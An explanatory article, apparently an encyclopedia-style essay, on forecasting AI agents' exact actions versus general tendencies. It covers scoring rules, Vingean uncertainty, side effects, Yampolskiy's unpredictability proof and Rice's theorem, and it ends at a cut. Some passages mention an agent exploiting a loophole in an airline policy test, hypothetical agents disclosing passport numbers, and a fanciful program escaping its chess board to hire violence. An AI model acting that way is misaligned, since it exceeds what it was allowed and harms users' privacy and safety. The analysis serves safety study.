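# Predicting what AI agents will do: exact actions and general tendencies

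## What does it mean to predict an agent's behaviour?

An AI agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions over several steps, for example to search the web, edit files or buy something for its user. Predicting an agent's behaviour means stating in advance something about what it will do. Predictions can be exact or general, and a forecaster can be much better at one kind than the other. An *exact prediction* specifies a single action, such as the next link the agent will open, or every action in a run. A *general prediction* leaves the individual steps open and forecasts either how a run will end or a *tendency*, which is how often, or under what conditions, the agent shows a kind of behaviour, such as how often it will overspend in a year of use.

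### An agent that books a trip

Suppose a traveller asks an agent for a return flight from Madrid to Oslo, leaving on a Friday, for at most €300. The agent searches, reads the results, opens a few fares, checks what each one includes, fills in the passenger's details and pays. Its environment is everything it acts on and gets answers from, which here means airline sites, a payment service, and the traveller when the agent asks her a question.

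An agent's *policy* is the rule, possibly a random one, that it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a survey of methods that train agents by trial and error, describes a loop in which the policy picks an action, the environment sends back an observation, and the agent updates its internal state before the policy picks again. In many of today's agents, the policy is a large language model together with the software around it, which passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this software the harness and treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and harness together. A forecast about the model alone is therefore incomplete, because changing the harness changes the policy.

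One complete run, with every observation and action in order, is a *trajectory*. Its probability is a product with two factors for each step:

$$P(\tau)=\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,P_{\text{env}}(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$, $\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$ is the probability that the policy selects action $a_t$, and $P_{\text{env}}$ is the probability that the environment returns observation $o_{t+1}$. Because of $P_{\text{env}}$, even someone who knew the policy perfectly would have to guess which fares will sell out during the run.

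A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens in the environment. For the trip, it might assign 1 for a valid ticket within budget and 0 for anything else, so two runs can earn the same reward even if they differ at every step. Designers use a reward function to train an agent, and theorists use it to define an agent as the one whose policy has the highest expected total reward.

### Five levels of prediction

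| Level | A forecast for the trip |
|---|---|
| Next action | "It will now open the 07:10 fare." |
| Whole trajectory | Every search, click and message, in order, up to the payment |
| Final result | "The traveller will have a valid ticket within budget." |
| Rate over many runs | "About 95 in 100 such requests will end with a valid ticket." |
| Behaviour under changed conditions | "If the airline's site goes down, it will ask before paying more elsewhere." |

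Exact prediction covers the next action and the whole trajectory; general prediction covers the rest.

A prediction of an agent's next action can be more or less detailed. "It will search for flights" and "it will search for Madrid to Oslo, 13 November, one adult" both predict the next action, but the first is far easier to get right. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) had the language model Qwen3-32B guess its own next tool call almost as soon as it began to write, so that slow tools could start while it was still reasoning. On GAIA, a set of research questions that call for tools such as web search, the guess named the right tool 98.3% of the time but had the exact arguments, such as the word-for-word search query, only 7.6% of the time. Guessing from outside the model can be harder still. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) used faster models to guess an agent's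 next action in games, online shopping and web search, and reached at most 55% accuracy.

Prediction errors compound over a whole trajectory. If the booking takes 20 steps and the agent picks at random among three equally good choices at each, there are $3^{20}$ = 3,486,784,401 possible trajectories, and even the best possible forecaster has about a one in 3.5 billion chance of naming the right one. The three-way tie is a harsh assumption, but even a forecaster who is right 90% of the time at each step, independently, gets all 20 steps right in only $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of runs.

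The final result obeys different arithmetic, because its probability is the *sum* of the probabilities of all the trajectories that lead to it. If 95% of those 3.5 billion equally likely runs end with a valid ticket within budget, then "a valid ticket within budget" is 95% likely, although each run that would make it true is almost certain not to happen. Whether the agent compares luggage rules before or after departure times makes no difference to the ticket. (Vingean uncertainty is the name for a stronger version, in which an observer is less sure of a capable agent's next action while being more sure of the result it will reach.)

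The 95% is an invented figure, and it would be much too high for harder requests. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 agents on 533 solvable trip-planning tasks. Each task involved fitting flights, hotels, cars and attractions into one budget, and most included needs the traveller hadn't stated. The strongest agent, which ran on GPT-5.6, met every constraint on 46.2% of the tasks. The median agent did so on 6.6%, and the weakest on none.

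A forecast of a result also needs a result that someone can check. Anthropic separates the transcript, in which an agent may say that it has booked the flight, from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. Even when the outcome can be checked, whether it counts as a success depends on who set the criteria. On a flight-booking problem in the τ2-bench test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's judgement, found the user a better solution. A forecast that it would pass would have been wrong, even if a forecast that it would serve the customer well was right.

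We can be nearly certain of an agent's success rate over many runs and still be unsure how any single run will go. If each booking succeeds with probability 0.95, independently of the others, then 1,000 bookings will almost always yield between 930 and 970 successes. But if a travel office needs 20 bookings in a row to succeed, the chance that they all do is only $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Both calculations depend heavily on independence, which can fail. For example, when an airline redesigns its website, many bookings can fail on the same morning.

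An agent's past record, however long, may be a poor guide to its behaviour when conditions change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes an agent that has correctly learned the effects of its actions in a familiar environment and always takes the action it expects to be best. It calls the agent *weakly predictable* under a change if the record rules out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the record rules out all but one. Sometimes the record rules out none, as in the paper's example of a medical system that chooses between treatments A and B for patients whose blood pressure a second drug will now hold fixed. Two internal models of the disease fit every past observation equally well. Under the first, the expected score after the change is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B; under the second, it is 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. The system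 will choose B if it has learned the first model and A if it has learned the second, and an observer cannot find out which it has learned by collecting more records from before the change.

### Randomness in the agent, ignorance in the observer

A forecaster may give 50% to the morning flight for either of two reasons. The agent may pick at random between two equal fares, as a language model can when its software draws each word from a probability distribution. Statisticians call this *aleatoric* uncertainty, and reading the traveller's profile would not reduce it. Or the profile may contain the note "no flights before nine", which the agent has read and the forecaster has not. The forecaster's uncertainty is then *epistemic*, and reading the note would remove it.

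The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the observer's model. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) warns against treating the two as absolute, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) illustrates why with a die, whose roll is determined by microscopic details and is random only under a coarser model that omits them. Software agents are often similar. Their "random" draws usually come from a generator that produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed, so an engineer who has the seed, the agent's model and all the inputs faces much less randomness than the customer does.

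*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) distinguishes ignorance that more samples of the same kind can remove from ignorance that only data from elsewhere can remove. For example, a million logs of ordinary bookings may contain nothing about how the agent behaves during an airline strike, but one simulated strike might show how it does. Similarly, the observer needs to see how the medical system behaves with the new drug.

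Predictability is therefore relative to what the predictor knows and can compute. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines it in terms of the best forecaster available within a fixed budget. The paper describes six imaginary self-driving systems that all succeed on 62.5% of journeys but differ in how well their success on a given journey can be predicted. For one system, a formula that uses only how winding the road is predicts success well. For others, the formula must also include fog. For two of the six, no simple formula using those variables seems to work.

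The Qwen experiment shows the same dependence in a real model. Guesses at the exact arguments were right 7.6% of the time when the model had barely begun to reason, 61.0% after 80% of the reasoning and 97.5% at the end. The agent and the action stayed the same, but the predictor had more information. The later guesses are less useful, though, because Bai and colleagues wanted lead time and most of it has gone by then. In the extreme case, a forecaster could get the right answer by running an exact copy of the agent with the same random draws, provided the forecaster had enough computing power to repeat all of the agent's computation and already knew how the environment would respond.

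### How to score a forecast

One booking cannot show whether a forecast of 95% was right, so judging a forecaster takes many forecasts. A common check is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if the bookings to which she gave 70% succeed about 70% of the time, and her other probabilities match the observed frequencies similarly well.

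This is a weaker test than it sounds. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine weather that alternates, with rain on odd days and none on even days. One forecaster says 100% and 0% in turn, and the other says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, though only one of them has noticed the pattern. A forecaster can even guarantee calibration by a mechanical procedure, whatever the weather does. Foster and Hart conclude that a test of expertise should use the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities $p_i$ and what happened, $y_i$ (1 if the event occurred and 0 if not):

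$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The forecaster who saw the pattern scores 0 and her rival 0.25.

A good forecaster will usually score above zero, however. Take a booking that succeeds with probability 0.7, and a forecaster who knows this and says 0.7. Her expected score is

$$0.7\,(0.7-1)^2+0.3\,(0.7-0)^2=0.063+0.147=0.21$$

and no other number would do better. In general, if the true probability is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected score is $q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$. Announcing 0.9 out of bravado raises it to 0.25, and announcing certainty raises it to 0.30. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper when the honest probability, and nothing else, earns the best expected score.

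The 0.21 is the lowest possible score only for a forecaster who cannot tell the cases apart. If the 70% are domestic trips that always succeed and the other 30% are foreign trips that always fail, anyone who knows the destination can score 0. Foster and Hart split the Brier score into a calibration part and a part they call refinement, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases given the same forecast. A forecaster who knows the agent better gets a lower refinement score.

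Brier scores from different settings are not comparable, because $q(1-q)$ varies with the event. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated several medical populations. Perfect forecasts had a median score of 0.168 in one population, while forecasts with an added bias of 10 percentage points had a better (lower) median score of 0.064 in another. The same problem arises with agents. Someone who used each agent's overall success rate in TREK as the forecast for every task would score about 0.25 on the strongest agent and about 0.06 on the median one. The median agent is easier to forecast because it nearly always fails.

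### Foreseeing and explaining

An agent's failure can usually be explained afterwards, but a correct explanation doesn't mean that anyone could have predicted the failure. For example, a log might show that an agent booked the wrong Friday because it took "next Friday" to mean this week's, a mistake nobody had reason to expect. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to bring a parcel, and argues that the key question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, because people need to know this to decide where they can safely use the robot.

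Hindsight can also make forecasters look better than they were. Foster and Hart note that anyone can correct a miscalibrated record afterwards. If it rained on 40% of the days with a forecast of 70%, changing each of those forecasts to 40% makes the record calibrated, but too late to help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. They also prove that a forecaster can gain as much in the long run without hindsight, by replacing each new forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when she made the same forecast.

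An explanation becomes a prediction when someone uses it to say what will happen in new cases. If the agent misreads relative dates, for example, requests for "next Friday" should fail more often than requests for "13 November". Anyone can test this by writing down a probability of failure for each group and then running the bookings. A predictor can also forecast partway through a task, after the agent has produced its output but before anyone relies on it. For the trip, that means looking at the chosen flight just before payment, when forecasting is easier and the traveller can still avoid paying for the wrong flight.

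## Why are tendencies and results often easier to foresee than single actions?

A general prediction can come true for either of two reasons. In *averaging*, the chance events that make each run hard to predict tend to cancel out over many runs, leaving a stable rate. This works for dice and house fires as well as for agents. In *steering*, an agent keeps choosing actions that bring it closer to its goal within a single run, so it can reach the same result by many different routes. To rely on steering, an observer has to know something about the agent's goal and skill. The two fail in different circumstances, so it matters which one a forecast relies on.

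### Patterns and particular events

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1974) contrasted specific predictions about individual events with "mere pattern predictions", which describe the general attributes of a structure but not its individual elements. An economist can say under what conditions a market will settle at prices where supply equals demand, but can't calculate those prices, because they depend on what every buyer and seller knows, which nobody can gather in one place. Hayek noted that Spanish scholars of the sixteenth century had made the same point, holding that only God could know the "mathematical price" of a thing. Pattern predictions still have content, because events can refute them. Hayek said his own theory of unemployment would be wrong if wages rose generally, the money supply stayed constant and no unemployment followed.

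Hayek thought statistics could replace knowledge of the individual elements only in what the mathematician Warren Weaver called unorganized complexity, where the outcome depends on how often each kind of element occurs. In organized complexity, it also depends on how the elements are connected. For example, an insurer can forecast next year's house fires across a country from last year's rate because a fire in one town doesn't affect houses in another. The same rate is a poor guide to fires in a crowded wooden city, where they spread from roof to roof.

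Scheall's *Lesser degrees of explanation* distinguishes two obstacles in Hayek's account. The *data problem* is that nobody can collect the facts a full model would need, and the *theory problem* lies in the models themselves. With software agents, the data problem is often smaller. An engineer can record every input an agent receives, but she has no theory that predicts its exact actions from that record as reliably as running the agent does.

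### One act and thirty acts

Personality psychologists spent decades arguing over whether people have stable tendencies. They usually measured consistency with a correlation. For example, they ranked people by how honestly they behaved in one situation, then checked whether the ranking held in another. A correlation of 1 means that the first ranking predicts the second perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help predict it. The correlations were disappointingly low from the start, including in Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May's tests of schoolchildren's honesty, published in 1928. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel used such findings to argue that broad traits are a weak basis for predicting how someone will act in a particular situation.

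Seymour Epstein argued in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979) that people look far more consistent when researchers average their behaviour over many occasions. He said psychologists had been correlating single acts instead. A single act is a poor measure of a person, much as one exam question is a poor measure of a pupil, because too much else affects it.

A short derivation shows how large the effect can be. Treat each act as the sum of a person's tendency and everything else that influenced the act, and choose units in which the total variance is 1. If two acts by the same person correlate at $r$, the tendency accounts for a variance of $r$ and everything else for $1-r$. Averaging $k$ acts leaves the first part alone and shrinks the second to $(1-r)/k$, provided that the other influences are independent from one act to the next. The correlation between two separate averages of $k$ acts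 is therefore

$$r_k=\frac{r}{r+(1-r)/k}=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. With $r=0.2$ and $k=30$, it gives

$$\frac{30\times 0.2}{1+29\times 0.2}=\frac{6}{6.8}\approx 0.88$$

Five acts are enough to raise the correlation from 0.2 to 0.56, and ten raise it to 0.71.

Averaging many past acts does not make the next single act much easier to predict. Under the same assumptions, the average of 30 past acts correlates at only 0.42 with a single new one, so it accounts for about 18% of the variation. An endless record would account for 20%. Mischel's pessimism about single acts is therefore compatible with Epstein's optimism about averages. If booking agents differ in how readily they overspend, thirty bookings by each would show fairly well which agents will overspend more over the next thirty,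 but would still leave any agent's next booking in doubt.

Averaging doesn't settle whether people behave consistently across situations, which was also part of the dispute. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* reports that by 1979 Mischel accepted that behaviour is substantially stable over time but still saw little consistency between situations. It adds that too few researchers had studied the question in natural settings. Mischel (2004) later argued that personality is consistent in how each person's behaviour varies from one situation to another. For example, someone may be reliably patient with customers and impatient with colleagues, and an overall score for patience would hide both facts.

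An average over mixed situations can also mislead when the mixture changes. Suppose an agent always asks before paying for a flight and never asks before paying for a hotel. If half of its bookings are flights, it asks 50% of the time. If hotels rise to 90% of its bookings, the rate falls to 10%, even though the agent's policy hasn't changed. A forecaster who had kept separate records for flights and hotels would have predicted the new rate correctly.

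### What a rate leaves out

Even when a behaviour is rare, its total over many uses can be predictable although the individual cases are not. Suppose that an agent does something harmful in 1 use out of 100,000, and that people use it a million times, each use independent of the others. The expected number of harmful cases is 10, and the actual number will fall between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time. The chance of no case at all is about 1 in 22,000. An operator can therefore plan for roughly ten harmful cases, but to predict which uses will be harmful she would need information that distinguishes one use from another, such as the content of the request.

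Copies of one model, however, aren't independent the way houses in distant towns are. They share the same parameters, so an input that makes one copy fail will tend to make the others fail too. Suppose nothing goes wrong in 99 years out of 100, but in the other year a change to a popular payment page gives each use a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Over the long run, a million uses a year still produce 10 failures a year on average, a rate of 1 in 100,000. But the operator will see no failures in almost every year and about 1,000 in a bad one.

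For $n$ uses that each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two of which correlate at $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

The second term shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, but the first does not. In the payment-page example, $\rho$ is only about 0.001, which would be very hard to notice in a sample. It still makes the year's failure rate as uncertain as it would be with about 1,000 independent uses instead of a million. Running more copies of the agent wouldn't reduce this uncertainty. The operator would learn more from testing the agent on a changed payment page.

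### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Averaging also helps predict chess play. *Time and Difficulty* (Regan, 2024) describes a model that gives every legal move a probability, based partly on strong chess programs' evaluations of the move. The model then projects totals over a series of moves, with margins of error. But a beginner can predict, without such statistics, that they will lose to a world champion.

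In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, asks what that knowledge consists of. He imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing an ordinary grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position, his best guess for either player is the move that looks best to him, so he makes the same forecast for both. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of the result, and he puts most of his probability on a Kasparov win. A draw or a win for Mr. G would count against that forecast.

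This combination of doubt about the moves and confidence in the result is called *Vingean uncertainty*. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence and got a rejection letter from his editor that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." According to *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment and mathematics, the more powerful we believe a chess program is, the surer we are that it will win and the less sure we are of its next move. The part about the next move has exceptions. A beginner's blunders are also hard to guess, and when only one move avoids immediate defeat, a strong player is easier to predict than a beginner.

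A thought experiment in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* separates the two forecasts completely. An observer plays against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Before each of its moves, she writes down a probability for every move it could legally make. She then plays a second, imaginary opponent called RandomBlue, which picks each move by drawing at random from the probabilities she would have written down for Deep Blue in that position. By construction, she has the same expectations of both opponents at every turn. Yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. (Yudkowsky had used an earlier version in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), with a player that drew from his own forecasts of Kasparov.)

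Both expectations can be reasonable. Suppose Deep Blue is winning and has three plausible moves, A, B and C, only one of which keeps the win. The observer can't tell which one it is, but she believes Deep Blue can identify it.

| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it plays A | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability that A keeps the win, given that it plays A | 1 | 1/3 |
| Probability that it keeps the win through five such positions | 1 | 1/243 |

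The observer assigns a probability of 1/3 because she doesn't know which move is best. Deep Blue can evaluate the moves better than she can, so its choice correlates with their quality. RandomBlue draws its move at random from her forecast, so its choice can be no better informed than she is. Her uncertainty about Deep Blue's move is epistemic, because a deeper analysis of the board would remove it, while her uncertainty about RandomBlue's move is aleatoric, because it comes from the random draw.

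A perfect reasoner couldn't hold both beliefs. The moves of a chess game determine who wins, so anyone who could follow every line of play to its end would get the same forecast of the winner from the same forecasts of the moves. She would also see which move was best and put all of her probability on it, and RandomBlue would then play as well as Deep Blue. Real observers lack the computing power to do this, so they forecast the result from what they know about the player.

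RandomBlue's strength therefore depends on whose forecasts it uses. Arbital notes that an observer who knows nothing about chess is calibrated if she gives each of White's 20 legal opening moves a 5% probability. A RandomBlue based on her forecasts would choose moves without regard to their quality. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* proposed using Kasparov's forecasts of his own moves instead, and expected the resulting player to be extremely strong. Another commenter thought Kasparov would still beat it because it would occasionally make mistakes.

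Slips matter because the chance of making one grows over a game. Suppose that in each position the observer gives 1% to moves that look terrible, since one of them might be a deep sacrifice that she doesn't understand. Suppose also that nearly all of these moves are blunders. Deep Blue will make such a move only when the sacrifice works, but RandomBlue will make at least one by chance in a 40-move game with probability $1-0.99^{40}$, or about 33%. Another commenter objected that a forecaster should give zero to any move that Kasparov would never make. She should do that for moves she can rule out, but the 1% covers moves that she can't judge.

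### What a surprising move reveals

Suppose that one of Deep Blue's possible moves would let the observer capture its queen. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the move is a winning sacrifice and a 90% chance that it is a blunder. She also assumes that Deep Blue would certainly play it if it wins and would play it 1% of the time, through some defect, if it doesn't. Her forecast for the move is then

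$$0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.01=0.109$$

If Deep Blue plays the sacrifice, the probability that it wins rises from 10% to $0.1/0.109$, or about 92%. If RandomBlue plays it, the probability stays at 10%, because RandomBlue makes the move 10.9% of the time whether it wins or not. An unexpected move should therefore make the observer more pessimistic about her game if Deep Blue plays it, and more optimistic if RandomBlue does.

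In both cases, the surprise can make her more confident of the result. One commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* pointed out that you can't predict the moves of an opponent who plays at random, but you can predict that you will win, and every bafflingly bad move makes you more confident. Unpredictable moves with a predictable result therefore don't prove intelligence. The difference is whom the surprises favour. Yudkowsky contrasted the "creative unpredictability of intelligence" with the "noisy unpredictability of a random number generator" in a line that Yampolskiy (2019) used as an epigraph in *Unpredictability of AI*.

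### Pinballs, thermostats and drivers

Yudkowsky's other example in *Belief in Intelligence* is a visitor in a strange city whose friend is driving him to the airport. The visitor can't predict which way his friend will go at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. Yudkowsky compares this with two ordinary ways of forecasting. An astronomer can predict the planets' positions by calculating their motion step by step. Someone who knows that a coin starts heads up and turns over every minute can tell, without working through each turn, that it will show heads after a hundred minutes, and can do the same for any minute in between. The visitor can predict the destination but none of the turns, and he could predict the same destination from any starting point in the city.

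The first commenter objected that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off all the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and this doesn't show that gravity is intelligent. The best reply came from a reader who imagined the machine as a network of tubes in which the ball falls left or right at random. Knowing the probabilities at every junction is enough to show that the ball reaches the bottom. With Kasparov, the observer's probabilities for each move aren't enough, as the RandomBlue example shows. She also has to know that he is trying to win. Another reader noted that water doesn't flow uphill for a while in order to flow further downhill later, but a driver will go away from the airport for a while to reach a motorway.

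Steering doesn't require much intelligence, however. A further comment gives the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. We can predict the room's temperature months ahead, but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The temperature is predictable because the thermostat varies the heating to cancel out these disturbances. If the heating ran on a fixed schedule, we would know when it would come on but could no longer predict the temperature.

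### When the argument holds

The visitor's confidence rests on several beliefs about the driver, and Yudkowsky lists them: the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. If the belief about what the friend wants is wrong, skill makes matters worse, since a skilled driver who wants his guest to miss the flight will probably succeed. Suppose the visitor is 95% sure of his friend's intentions, and that a friend with other intentions would never take him to the airport. Then his forecast of arriving can't exceed 95%, however good the driving. For a very capable agent, nearly all of the remaining doubt about the result may be doubt about the goal. (How an observer can learn an agent's goal from its behaviour is a separate problem.)

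An agent can be competent in one domain and not in another. Yudkowsky describes the friend's knowledge of the city as a relation between the two, and it would not carry over to another city. Many of today's AI agents lack this competence even in ordinary work. In the TREK travel-planning test, even the strongest agent met every constraint on fewer than half of the tasks, so anyone who predicted success from the agent's goal would have been wrong more often than right. For such an agent, its past success rate on similar tasks is a better basis for a forecast than its goal.

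At the other extreme, a domain can be so simple that we can predict actions as well as results. Arbital notes that if a game is simple and closed enough, we may already know the best play. In noughts and crosses, for example, we could predict a superhuman player's result and also its moves, except when it chooses between equally good ones.

When opponents are about equally strong, the result is no longer certain, because they are all trying as hard as they can to win and their efforts largely cancel out. Yudkowsky can forecast a win for Kasparov because Mr. G is weaker. Hayek used a ball game between players of about equal skill to show what a specific prediction would require. Besides the players' general skill, a forecaster would need to know particular facts, such as each player's state of attention.

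Judging relative strength can be hard even for experts. After Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996, the computer scientist Drew McDermott told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best human players. Deep Blue won a six-game match against Kasparov the following year, and McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admitted the mistake. Knowing that both players wanted to win didn't help him predict the result, because he had misjudged their relative strength.

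### Side effects

Even when all of this holds, steering lets us predict only the results that are part of the goal. The visitor knows that he will reach the airport, but not whether the car will pass a school, take a toll road or splash a cyclist on the way, because these depend on the route, which he can't predict.

Let $G$ be the event that the agent reaches its goal and $S$ some side effect. Then

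$$P(S)=P(S\mid G)\,P(G)+P(S\mid \text{not }G)\,P(\text{not }G)$$

As the agent becomes more competent, $P(G)$ approaches 1 and $P(S)$ approaches $P(S\mid G)$, the share of *successful* runs that have the side effect. We can't infer this share from knowing that the agent will succeed. Two booking agents could each deliver a valid ticket within budget 95% of the time, and so have identical forecasts for the ticket, even though one never gives the traveller's passport number to a third party and the other does so in most runs.

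Knowing the goal helps the visitor predict side effects that would help or hinder it. He can be fairly sure that his friend won't crash, because a crash would mean missing the flight, and he might expect some speeding if they are late. Arguments about instrumental convergence concern effects that would help with almost any goal, such as gaining access to more money or information. But the visitor can't use the goal to predict a side effect that makes no difference to success, such as the soaked cyclist, because a driver who cares only about the flight has no reason to seek out or avoid the puddle.

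Greater capability can make such effects harder to foresee, because a more capable agent can find routes that the observer hasn't thought of. This matters little in chess. Yudkowsky claims to know Kasparov's motives only as far as the board is concerned, and the rules limit what can happen there. The observer may be unable to predict how many pawns will be left at the end, but nobody outside the game is affected. An agent with a browser and a payment card can affect many people and systems, in more ways than an observer can list in advance. A designer can change the goal to account for a side effect, for example by penalising any run that discloses the passport number, but she has to think of the side effect first.

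Averaging can fill part of this gap. An operator can examine 1,000 past runs, count how many disclosed the passport number, and forecast a similar rate for the next 1,000. The count is informative as long as the agent keeps booking in much the same way. But if the airline's site goes down, a capable agent might turn to a reseller that asks for a scan of the passport. Switching to the reseller may still produce a valid ticket, as forecast, but it makes the old disclosure rate useless, because that rate came from runs on the airline's site.

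## Is exact prediction of a more capable agent impossible?

In a complicated domain, a forecaster without a computer can't predict every action of a more capable agent. She can still predict many of its actions, predict more with a computer's help, or prove that the agent will never do certain things. Some arguments that exact prediction is impossible rely on the agent's greater skill. Others rely on limits that apply to all computer programs, or on how agents react to forecasts about themselves.

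### Vinge's Principle

*Vinge's Principle* holds that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Arbital argues that if a club player could tell, in any position, where Deep Blue would move, she could make those moves herself and play at least as well as Deep Blue. Since she can't play that well, she can't predict its move in every position. Anyone who writes a program to play superhuman chess therefore gives up the ability to predict its exact moves, at least "without machine aid".

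The argument applies only to a player who can predict *every* move. If a player predicted each of Deep Blue's moves with 95% accuracy, independently, and played the moves she predicted, she would match all 40 moves of a 40-move game only $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%, of the time. She would depart from its play twice a game on average, and a single blunder can lose the game. A player much weaker than Deep Blue could therefore predict most of its moves.

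Noughts and crosses is an exception because people can play it perfectly too. The board has nine squares with three possible contents each, so there are at most $3^9$ = 19,683 arrangements, few enough that greater intelligence can't improve on human play. But Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that this is true only if the program can do nothing except make moves on the board. Its example is a program that uses its transistors as a radio, reaches the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. That example is fanciful, but an AI agent that makes bookings has internet access from the start.

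### Strategies nobody thought of

An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* if people can't think of all the strategies it might use. Greater intelligence is one cause. But Arbital notes that an agent can be less competent than a human overall and still surprise people, because it searches among options that humans handle badly. Most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

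In *strong* uncontainability, the agent knows facts that we don't, and uses them in strategies we wouldn't recognise as good even if we saw them in advance. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house could have understood a plan to run river water over the walls. They couldn't have told from a sketch of an air conditioner that it would cool the house, because they didn't know the physics behind it. Requiring approval for an agent's plans doesn't solve this problem, since the reviewer can't tell what the plans will do.

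The room for such strategies depends on the domain. Arbital's contributors, whom Yampolskiy quotes, expect a lot of room in human psychology, which is complicated and poorly understood. They expect little in ordinary chemistry, where we can be confident that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent won't turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy presents the imitation argument as a proof about superintelligence. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction:

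1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then she can make the same decisions herself.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The conclusion follows if we accept the steps. Whether we should accept them depends on what help the person may use, what she knows, and what "smart" and "accurately" mean.

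The proof applies only to people working unaided. A reader commenting on Arbital's article objected that we could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its computations by hand. That would take far too long, because Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a minute, a person would need about 380 years to work through one second of its search. But someone with a fast enough computer could run an exact copy of the program and announce each move before the original made it. She could then make the same decisions as Deep Blue without being any smarter than before. We could count the computer as part of her, but the combination would no longer be a "person" in the sense that the definition of superintelligence requires.

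Running a copy isn't always safe, though. If the copy can reach the internet, running it to find out whether the agent would do something harmful may cause the harm.

The same commenter wondered whether intelligence means being able to reach a decision at all or reaching it quickly and efficiently. If speed counts, the person who needs 380 years can make the same decisions as the machine without being as smart, and the third step of the proof fails.

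Whether someone can predict an agent also depends on what information each of them has. A schoolchild with the answer key can predict what a mathematician will write in an exam, even if the child couldn't solve any of the problems. An agent that has read a private note may be unpredictable to someone much more intelligent who hasn't read it. To exclude such cases, the proof has to assume that the person and the machine have the same information and that the person can predict the machine in every situation, including ones nobody has prepared them for.

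The proof also requires "accurately" to mean without any mistakes. It shows only that the forecaster misses at least one decision, so she could still be right 99% of the time. Yampolskiy concedes that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible and says that his result only limits how good it can get. He also suggests estimating surprise as proportional to the gap in intelligence, but the proof doesn't support this because its conclusion is the same for small and large gaps.

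Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, later listed the proof as established but not rigorous, and questioned the definition of "superhuman". They accept that the proof leaves room for imperfect but sufficiently precise predictions, and ask how much predictability is enough. That depends on the use. Predicting 95% of a booking agent's clicks would be enough for loading web pages early, but a traveller still wouldn't know whether her passport number will stay private.

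### What the halting problem rules out

Other limits on prediction apply to computer programs in general, however unintelligent. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose an algorithm that could do this, a checker, existed. We could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code. If the checker's answer is "it stops", the program runs forever, and if the answer is "it runs forever", the program stops. The checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

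Rice's theorem extends the result to any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever send a passport number to a stranger. For any program Q that cannot send anything, we can write a new program that runs Q and then sends the number to a stranger. The new program sends the number if and only if Q stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

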